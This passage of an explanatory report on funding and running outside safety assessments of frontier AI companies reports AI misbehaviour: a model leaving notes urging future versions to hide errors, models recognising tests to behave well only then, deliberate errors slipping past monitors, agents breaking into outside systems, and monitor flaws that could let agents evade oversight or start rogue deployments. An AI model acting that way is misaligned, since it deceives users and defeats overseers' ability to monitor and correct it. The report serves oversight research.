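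Faculty is probably technically independent by the tests in IEEE 1012, since it evaluates models that Anthropic built. It is not financially independent. Its managerial independence is doubtful, because Anthropic chose Faculty and told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve the reports of new evaluator firms. Under ISO/IEC 17020, Faculty looks more like a type C body than a type A body, because its parent company helps others adopt the product under inspection.

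There is a reasonable case for choosing Accenture. It is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, which a small evaluator might not be. It can also recruit quickly, and it knows how businesses use AI, which Anthropic values. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators who might notice what Faculty missed. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical.

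The commercial tie is still a problem. If Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt Claude, a damning report from Faculty could make that work harder to sell, even if a neutral fund paid Faculty. To remove the conflict, Accenture would have to give up that work, or Anthropic would have to choose an evaluator that has no such business. Otherwise, readers would need strong evidence that the people who sell Claude have no influence over the people who test it.

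Anthropic's stated reason for direct payment is that the work is important and urgent. It concedes that there is no settled system for funding the work, and says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. This partly answers the objection to the fee, but not the objection to the joint business.

### What refusing payment achieves

The nonprofit METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating how the company's agents came to attack Hugging Face, an open-source developer platform, in July 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a contractor worked on METR's report on the attack. METR also assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

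A developer can't threaten to withhold a fee from a monitor that doesn't charge one. But METR needs access to models that the public can't use, and it doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that both give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. METR and Redwood Research, its partner on the OpenAI investigation, also disclosed that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their findings.

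METR's refusal of payment hasn't ended doubts about its independence. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, point to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties don't show that a finding is wrong, but they make it harder for METR to persuade someone who already suspects it of favouring one company. The disclosures are useful partly because they let readers judge the ties for themselves.

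### Job moves and shares

The people who understand frontier models best often learned about them at the companies that build them. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) worry about people moving between developers and assessment organisations in either direction. An assessor who hopes for a job at a developer may avoid embarrassing it, and a former employee may join an assessment organisation while still owning shares in the developer.

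Suppose an assessor has $2 million in shares of the company she is assessing, and her report could delay a product and lower their value by 5%. Honest reporting would then cost her $100,000. She may be honest anyway, but outsiders can't know that. Selling the shares would remove the conflict, but Koivula and Tlaie note that people usually can't cash out their shares in AI companies for some time. Until she can sell, her organisation could keep her off assessments of that company and, ideally, of its close competitors.

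The amounts at stake could soon grow. Reuters describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings. If they list, a bad report could cost shareholders a great deal. A bonus linked to a developer's share price would create the same conflict of interest as owning the shares.

A waiting period before assessors may join a company they have assessed would partly address the conflict of interest created by the prospect of a job there. If the period is too long, talented people may refuse to become assessors, and the field is already small. METR, for example, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. A shorter waiting period combined with public disclosure seems more practical. Several evaluators already answer questions about conflicts of interest under a voluntary standard called AEF-1.

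An assessor may also have a commercial reason to be harsh. Apollo Research tested Anthropic's auto mode while selling a monitor that does a similar job. It could gain if customers lost confidence in auto mode, but lose future access if its report angered Anthropic. There is no reason to expect these incentives to cancel out.

### Who should pay

The four main sources of money put pressure on assessors in different ways:

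| Source of money | Who usually chooses the assessor | Main pressure on the assessor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fees | The developer | To keep the contract | Anthropic and Faculty |
| Philanthropy | The assessor and developer, by agreement | To keep donors and access | METR |
| Pooled levy | The fund | To please whoever controls the fund | The proposal from Koivula and Tlaie |
| Public money | The government | To fit the government's priorities | The UK's AI Security Institute |

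Direct fees are quick to set up and can grow with the work, but they repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. A long contract that the developer can't cancel after a bad report would help, although the assessor would still think about renewal.

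A monitor funded by philanthropy doesn't need a fee from the company it assesses, but it still needs the company's invitation. Philanthropic funding can also be unpredictable. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. A change in donors' interests could reverse such growth. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unreliable to support enough assessors. Some donors may also have investments in the companies being assessed.

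Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Their 2025 estimate is $10 million to $50 million per company. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year. That money is for building capacity as well as for fees, but it suggests that a leading AI company could afford the levy.

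The harder problem is who controls the fund. Koivula and Tlaie propose an independent nonprofit to run it, with advice from industry and civil society, but they want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start it. If contributions are voluntary, a company could threaten to stop paying after an unfavourable assessment. The Gujarat experiment doesn't show how to prevent this, because the researchers raised the money for the central fund and the plants never paid into it.

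Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate between companies. Rotation is sensible but gives weak protection by itself. Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could audit the same plant, and its auditors learned to please plant owners in general.

With public funding, the developer might neither pay the assessor nor choose it. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic proposed state or pooled funding in its policy framework in June 2026. But a government may want its AI industry to grow, and it can cut an assessor's budget. A compulsory levy would be harder for companies or the government to withdraw, especially if a body controlled by neither chose the assessors. That body would also need money for a second group to recheck some of the work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

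## Outside assessors inside AI companies

Even an assessor with no financial reason to be lenient with a company can miss a serious problem without access to the part of the company where it occurs. Until 2026, outside assessors mostly worked from their own offices. The developer let them use a nearly finished model through an API, an interface for sending text to the model and receiving its answers. They had a few days or weeks to look for dangerous abilities or behaviour. In an embedded assessment, the assessors work within the company, usually in its offices, with access to internal systems, records and staff.

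### What a test of the finished model misses

A finished model's answers don't show how it learned to give them. If a model never resists when testers try to shut it down, it may accept shutdown in general, or its developer may have trained it to do well on that particular test. John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, argues that only the training data and logs can settle such a question, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Someone who tests only the released model might also miss problems that appear during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and misbehaviour from users.

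Apollo Research has argued since at least 2024 that outsiders need to examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers, and the argument has become stronger as models have learned to recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well for the assessor and differently in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those. In 1,000 tests it would misbehave 0.5 times on average instead of ten, and the assessor would have a 61% chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

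Other risks come from how a company uses its own models. Developers have their most capable models write code, run experiments and help train other models, often with permissions that no customer's agent has. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, lists incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which models undergoing internal tests broke into other organisations' systems. At Anthropic and Meta, misconfigured test environments let the models reach the internet, a mistake nobody could have found by sending the models questions through an API.

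Outsiders also can't reach a developer's internal monitors. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking some of the monitors that watch its own agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. One could cause the monitoring system to miss some of the agents' activity. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

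A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test remotely, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the outsiders would struggle to verify that it matched the original, and the developer would have to update it whenever the original changed. A copy with correctly configured monitors would have hidden the flaw that METR found.

The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessors can't replace a developer's own safety staff, who know the systems much better, but can add specialist expertise and a fresh perspective.

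### Designing an embedded assessment

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its assessors should settle before work begins. They focus on the risks from a developer's internal use of AI.

| Question | Options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What do the assessors examine? | The monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what agents can do, or whether models behave as intended | All three, as a minimum |
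| How do they gather information? | From infrastructure, staff and documents | All three, with the access of an employee doing similar work |
| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed time, a flexible time or continuously | Continuously |
| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
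| What terms govern it? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all of these in advance |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, a statement that it happened, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody formally, a senior employee, an oversight body or a government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government if that fails |

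"Employee-like" access here means the access given to staff who do similar risk assessments, or to senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. The assessors should also get anything else they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. Putting the burden on the developer means assessors don't have to explain why they need a record before they know what is in it.

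The case for continuous assessment is that a developer's models, permissions and monitors change all the time. Assessors who visit for three weeks can report a weakness, but they may leave before the company introduces a fix, so they can't check whether it works. A team already inside when an incident happens can start investigating sooner, because it has accounts, legal agreements and some knowledge of the systems. But a permanent team may become too comfortable with the company, so its members might need to rotate.

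Some options that make an assessment acceptable to a developer also make its results less informative. Charnock and colleagues mention that an exit clause could let a developer withdraw before the assessors publish. Suppose ten companies take part and the three with the worst results leave. The public would read seven fairly reassuring reports and might conclude that the industry was in good shape. An exit clause would do less damage if the assessor could at least announce that a company had withdrawn.

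### Testing a developer's safety claims

Whether a model is safe is too broad a question for a few months' work. In its assessment at OpenAI, Apollo Research will instead test four specific claims about subversion, which means attempts by a model to undermine the safety measures that apply to it or to later models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the claims from OpenAI's announcement:

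1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo Research proposes a "training-run assessment" for claims about training. The assessors examine versions of the model saved during training, the tasks it practised on, its attempts at them and the rewards it received. They also examine how the developer responded to warning signs. For example, they could look for cases where a model hid a mistake and received a high reward. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so many such cases would be evidence against the first claim, even if the finished model performed well in tests.

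The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. A company might search its records of internal use and find no attempts at subversion, but this means little if its monitors would have missed them. If misses are independent, a monitor that catches 90% of attempts has only a 1% chance of missing both of two attempts, while one that catches 10% has a 12% chance of missing all of 20. In OpenAI's results, Astra's deliberate errors often escaped monitors, so Apollo can't assume a high catch rate.

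Testing specific claims lets a reader see what the assessors examined and what would have counted as failure. But because the developer and assessor agree on the claims in advance, the claims may not cover a problem that neither has thought of. A more open-ended investigation would be more likely to find it.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR ran a broader assessment in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR tested the models, wrote a private report for each company, and then published a report on all four. The only embedded part of the assessment was the three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's monitors,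 which an Anthropic employee had initiated separately.

The report asks whether a company's internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR organised the evidence as a detective might:

- Means: what harmful actions could the agents take?
- Motive: might they try?
- Opportunity: could an attempt succeed despite the company's monitoring and other safeguards?

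METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make one that would be hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months as models improved.

So the companies' monitoring was not good enough to rule out a small rogue deployment. That does not mean one had happened, and "plausibly" can cover a wide range of likelihoods. The conclusion also covers four companies together, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them, so a reader can't tell whether one company's monitoring was much worse than the others'.

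METR did not need the companies' approval for the public report as a whole, although it had needed such approval for some earlier evaluations. But the companies could approve or redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR judged that none of the unmentioned redactions were that important, though the companies did remove some interesting supporting details. A company could also leave the pilot without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information.

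METR says its wish to stay on good terms with the companies influenced some of these choices, including which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant to the assessment, though these may not have belonged in the report anyway. METR stands by its conclusions.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Before then, METR and Redwood Research reviewed the monitoring system for OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, whose OpenAI-issued computers never left the building, but they had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff.

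The two researchers found several new weaknesses, some of which could have let agents avoid monitoring or act with more permissions than OpenAI intended. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not disclose what it had redacted.

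In each of the visits to Anthropic and OpenAI, only one or two outside researchers found serious gaps within a few weeks. This is good evidence that embedded assessments are useful, but it doesn't show how many gaps remain. To estimate that, a developer could have a second team search the same system separately. If the two teams found mostly the same weaknesses, few easy-to-find ones would probably remain.

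### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood also investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators initially had two days on site and returned twice at OpenAI's invitation, for six days in total. That amounts to at most 18 person-days of on-site work.

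According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly access data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They had to work from the records OpenAI gave them, so they asked how the company had compiled these and requested a fuller set of transcripts. These checks were important because if a company provides records only for the agents it already suspects, investigators can explain what those agents did but won't find any others.

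The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

An AI agent that searches transcripts for misbehaviour is also a monitor with a miss rate. If agents had cleared 10,000 transcripts and a researcher read a random 100 of them and found nothing important, the true share with something important could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, or 300 transcripts. Reading 1,000 and again finding nothing important would reduce this upper limit to about 30 transcripts. A sample can be informative even if it is a small share of the whole, but someone has to read it carefully, which is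 difficult in six days.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, suggests that the study was incomplete, and the investigators disclosed most of the reasons. But the alternative was probably to read a small part of the material and know nothing about the rest. More time on site, access to the model and a human check of the agents' work would have made the conclusions more reliable.

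TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers, including some at Apollo, think permanent outside observers could have prevented the attack. This is hard to know. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood found existed on or before 21 July, so an earlier review might have found them before the attack. But those weaknesses may not have mattered to the attack, and OpenAI would have had to fix them in time.

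### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR on 15 October, having already named Accenture's Faculty as an embedded evaluator. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer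 data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of assessor. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and may publish without approval. The top tier, whose only member was METR, has access close to an employee's. Faculty was therefore not in the top tier, although Anthropic had described Faculty's access as comparable to an employee's.

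The terms of METR's arrangement largely fulfil Amodei's promise. In early November, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the assessment prompted concern about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful models on its own. Anthropic evidently did not keep an uncomfortable conclusion from the public. But six people can't examine everything at a company of Anthropic's size, and the arrangement is voluntary.

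OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside neural networks).

| Assessor | Question | Access | Duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert safety measures, and would OpenAI detect it? | Selected models and versions from training, relevant data and monitoring records, and staff chosen by OpenAI | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
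| METR | Did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run? | Versions of the model from that run, with training, test and monitoring records | First phase covers one training run | OpenAI's general plan for public reporting |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended? | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks from early December | Transluce controls the report; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
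| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and how can OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Continuing collaboration | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire's role looks different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but the public will probably learn less from its work than from an independent assessment.

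The programme is much larger than the earlier visits. If Apollo's six people work full time, they will spend roughly 500 working days at OpenAI. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, which partly offsets the narrowness of Apollo's agreed claims.

OpenAI's programme still falls short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones reports that METR's work will also be narrower than METR proposed in October, when it wanted access to code and infrastructure similar to that of an employee studying the same questions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but agrees that it doesn't fulfil the pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a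 voluntary agreement with the US government, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that assessors were getting access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access. When Mowshowitz reviewed the programme in late November, it had been public for less than two weeks, so it was too early to judge whether OpenAI would expand it as promised.

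### Who may talk to the assessors

Apollo may suggest which OpenAI employees to interview, but OpenAI chooses them. If someone not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing." She told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all.

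Suppose an engineer knows that his team has been ignoring a monitor's alarms to meet a deadline. If he tells Apollo, OpenAI will find out that he wants to talk, so he may say nothing, even if nobody at OpenAI would have punished him. Former safety researchers at OpenAI have called the programme's conditions unacceptable, according to Mowshowitz.

OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that they have a way to get a company statement about anything they learn informally. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This check is reasonable, because an employee may be mistaken or have incomplete information. But OpenAI, the company being assessed, decides whether to confirm the information. Apollo's main protection is that it can report a refusal and explain how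 the refusal limits the conclusions.

Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Official records might show that someone closed a monitor's alarm an hour after it was raised, but not that the person never looked at it, which chat messages might reveal. But a company's chats also contain customers' problems, personal matters and plans for unreleased products, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Access to the channels where staff discuss alarms and incidents would be a sensible compromise.

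Anthropic's arrangement is more open. UA.News reports that the company encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. OpenAI could reasonably be cautious in a first pilot with several organisations, but Anthropic's approach suggests that a company can manage without a list of approved employees. If that approach continues to work, OpenAI's restriction will be harder to defend.

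### What the assessors may publish

Most of the agreements let assessors publish their own conclusions but allow the developer to keep some of the evidence private. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) points out that outsiders may then be unable to check how Apollo reached its conclusions. For example, a report might say that a monitor "missed a substantial share" of planted attacks, with the number redacted. Readers couldn't tell whether the monitor had missed 10% or 70%, which would call for very different responses.

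It therefore matters whether an assessor can talk about a redaction. METR and Redwood couldn't do so in the summer review of OpenAI's monitors. Under the November agreements, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and Transluce can say whether they made a meaningful difference. METR can go further at Anthropic, where it may describe the kind of information removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. An agreement that allows redactions only for a few listed reasons and lets the assessor dispute them publicly seems a fair balance.

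Transluce's agreement has a more serious restriction, which bars its staff from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though they will have access to at least one. Yet internal use is one of the main reasons to embed assessors. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. This gives the work some influence, but the public will have to trust the committee's response.

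Transluce will also report what access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it. Other assessors could easily do the same. If OpenAI refused four out of five requests, readers would know that Transluce did the assessment without most of the access it wanted, even if the reasons stayed secret.

### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An assessor might overhear a conversation about a new training method and could then take a job at a competitor. Remote access is also risky, because an attacker who stole an assessor's password might reach the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can be safer for this reason. The company can provide the computers, keep them in the building and record what the assessors do with them.

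Rules on later employment can reduce the remaining risk. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar wait before an embedded assessor joins a developer's competitor. They note that an assessor under strict rules could pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be able to move directly to a rival. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods.

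OpenAI can approve or reject individual members of some assessment teams, a practice that critics object to. Transluce says OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such approval rights are common where inspectors see sensitive material. For example, countries must consent to the individual inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to their nuclear facilities, partly to protect industrial secrets. But a company could use this process to keep out its toughest critics. Assessors could guard against this by publishing how many people the company rejected and on what grounds.

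Assessors also have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of test questions that the developer must not see in advance. A developer that read them could train a model to answer them correctly, and assessors would then learn little from the test about how the model behaves elsewhere. The questions are harder to keep secret during on-site work, since assessors may have to run their tests on the developer's computers. Assessors could hold some tests back until the last day or write new ones for each visit.

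Companies also have a legal reason for caution. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A similar order could force an AI company or its assessor to disclose an assessment meant to stay private. Charnock and colleagues warn that, as long as embedded assessments are voluntary, a company that accepts them takes on legal and reputational risks that a company with worse practices can avoid by refusing.

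## How much confidence an outside assessment can give

An outside assessment ends in a conclusion, such as "we found no evidence that the company's agents evade its monitors". Most readers will never see the records behind that conclusion, so they need to know how thoroughly the assessors looked and how much they accepted without checking. Accountants face the same problem when they check a company's financial statements, so they state which of two levels of assurance they are giving.

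### Limited and reasonable assurance

The two grades appear in IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for checking statements other than past financial accounts. In principle, an accountant could use it to check an AI company's statement that its monitor misses less than 5% of dangerous actions. The grades allow different levels of engagement risk, the risk that the accountant reaches an inappropriate conclusion about a statement that is wrong enough to matter to its readers. For reasonable assurance, the accountant must reduce this risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and accepts more risk, but the work must still clearly increase readers' confidence.

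According to Ciferi, an unofficial guide to the standard, an accountant giving limited assurance mainly asks questions and looks for inconsistent figures. For the monitor, the accountant might ask staff how they measured the 5% and compare it with the number of alarms. For reasonable assurance, the accountant would probably also rerun some of the tests, trace a sample of results back to the original transcripts and check whether anyone had left out awkward cases.

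The wording of the conclusion differs too. With reasonable assurance, the accountant gives an opinion that the statement is correct in all material respects, while limited assurance says only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest it is wrong. A hurried reader could take either as approval, but the value of the second depends on how thoroughly the accountant looked for errors.

Neither limited nor reasonable assurance is a guarantee. Suppose 100 companies make statements about their monitors and 20 of the statements are seriously wrong. If limited assurance work finds half of those 20, 90 companies receive a favourable report and ten of them don't deserve it. If reasonable assurance work finds 19, only one of the 81 favourable reports is mistaken. These detection rates are invented, and the standard leaves the acceptable level of risk to professional judgement. The real rates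 would be lower for a company that was hiding evidence.

An accountant who can't get enough evidence for either grade may be able to qualify the conclusion. If a qualified conclusion isn't enough, the standard requires the accountant to give no conclusion or to withdraw. AI assessors could usefully adopt this rule when a company withholds important records. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason.

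Accountants also need criteria to check a statement against, and there are few agreed criteria for AI. The word "assurance" also varies in meaning. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents an assurance process and tries it on a tool that labels business documents and another that allocates housing assistance. The paper borrows its report format from accounting but uses "assurance" for a constructive review throughout a system's development, and "audit" for a later check of its results. A company that calls its AI "independently assured" may therefore mean something quite different from what an accountant would mean.

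### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI companies. At each higher level, the auditors get more access, spend more time and take less of what the company says on trust. (Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could do such audits, so they know the work well but also have an interest in it.)

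| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditors still assume | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | That most of the company's statements are true | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to models' inner workings, samples of logs, incident records and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
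| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages, with authority to examine anything | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

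An AAL-1 audit might find no evidence, in three weeks of testing through an API, that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A reader may infer that standard tests would probably have exposed an obvious danger. The audit would probably miss abilities that only a skilled tester could bring out, and anything the company concealed. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that such an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000.

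Such an audit can also be accurate about the system it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, auditors might test a well-guarded public model while staff use a riskier one internally. Two components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company may also protect its API well but store its models carelessly, so a thief could run a stolen model without the safeguards that the auditors tested.

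At AAL-2, the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun some of the company's tests, try the system with its safeguards removed and ask staff how the company really makes decisions. They also compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They might conclude that they reproduced the company's test results and that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. A reader may infer that the company did what it claimed in the areas the auditors examined. The auditors would probably have noticed carelessness or selective reporting of results, but might have missed a determined fraud. Such an audit might cost $1 million or more.

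At AAL-3, the audit is presumed to cover everything the company does, and someone other than the company must fund it. The auditors could say, for example, that they see all major training runs as they happen and that the computing records rule out a large secret one. A reader may treat this as very likely true, but someone who believes that the company would use any opportunity to cheat still shouldn't rely on it where the stakes are very high.

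AI Assurance Level 4 (AAL-4) assumes that the company has both the resources and the motivation to deceive its auditors, so several independent teams check its hardware and try to defeat their own verification methods. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. They estimate that AAL-3 or AAL-4 would cost several million dollars a year, although nobody can carry out either yet.

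In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best current practice at AAL-1 and considered METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first audits at that level. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The embedded assessments that followed have some features of AAL-2, since Apollo's team will spend months at OpenAI with training records and METR has long-term access at Anthropic. But an AAL-2 audit also covers the company's practices broadly, whereas Apollo will test four agreed claims and interview staff whom OpenAI selects.

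Stating an audit's level of assurance will matter more as audits become compulsory. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to commission outside compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. If a summary omits that level, readers can't tell whether the auditors had API access for three weeks or worked inside the company for three years.

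### Audit levels and engineering levels

An AAL describes how confident auditors are in what they say about a company, whereas the similar-looking SILs, ASILs and DALs of safety engineering apply to a component or function. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Suppose auditors spend two years inside a company and establish beyond reasonable doubt that its monitor misses 40% of attempts to delete production data. The audit might reach AAL-3, but the monitor would not even meet SIL 1. If another company had an excellent monitor that had received only a three-week AAL-1 audit, its customers would be less certain of how well the monitor works, even though it is better.

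A favourable AAL-4 audit doesn't give the AI a high engineering level. The auditors might prove that a company ran exactly 30 representative tests, falsified none of them and caught every failure. Those results would still only show, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 10%. A good audit can support an engineering claim by showing that the test results are genuine, but the results also have to be strong enough for the claim.

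The AALs and DO-178's levels share a weakness because both grade the work people do rather than how often the result is wrong. Nobody has measured how many serious problems an AAL-2 audit misses, so "moderate assurance" is a reasonable judgement about the method, not a known detection rate.

### Complete and genuine records

Auditors at the lower levels mostly work from records that the company gives them. They need to know that nobody has altered the records and that nothing is missing, and it is usually harder to establish that nothing is missing.

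The best check for missing records is a second source that the company had no reason to falsify. Suppose the monitor's log covers 970,000 agent sessions in a month, but the system that bills departments for computing counted a million. Either the monitor missed 30,000 sessions or someone removed them from the log, and the auditors can ask for more records to find out which. If both systems take their count from the same database, their agreement is little evidence that the log is complete.

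Auditors can use the same idea to look for secret training runs. A company with 100,000 chips has three million chip-days in a 30-day month. If its records account for 2.8 million, the missing 200,000 would be enough to run 20,000 chips for ten days. Idle chips and failed jobs may explain the gap, but the company should be able to show this. Brundage and colleagues call this method compute accounting. They warn that it is technically difficult, and that auditors at lower levels will probably have to trust what companies say about their computing.

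People can also reveal that records are missing. Brundage and colleagues want protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for reporting hidden computing. An engineer may know that a team turned off logging for a weekend, which no one could prove from the surviving logs.

### A hash-chained log

To check whether anyone has altered a log, auditors can use a hash function, a calculation that turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. In a hash-chained log, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it:

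Hₙ = hash(Hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

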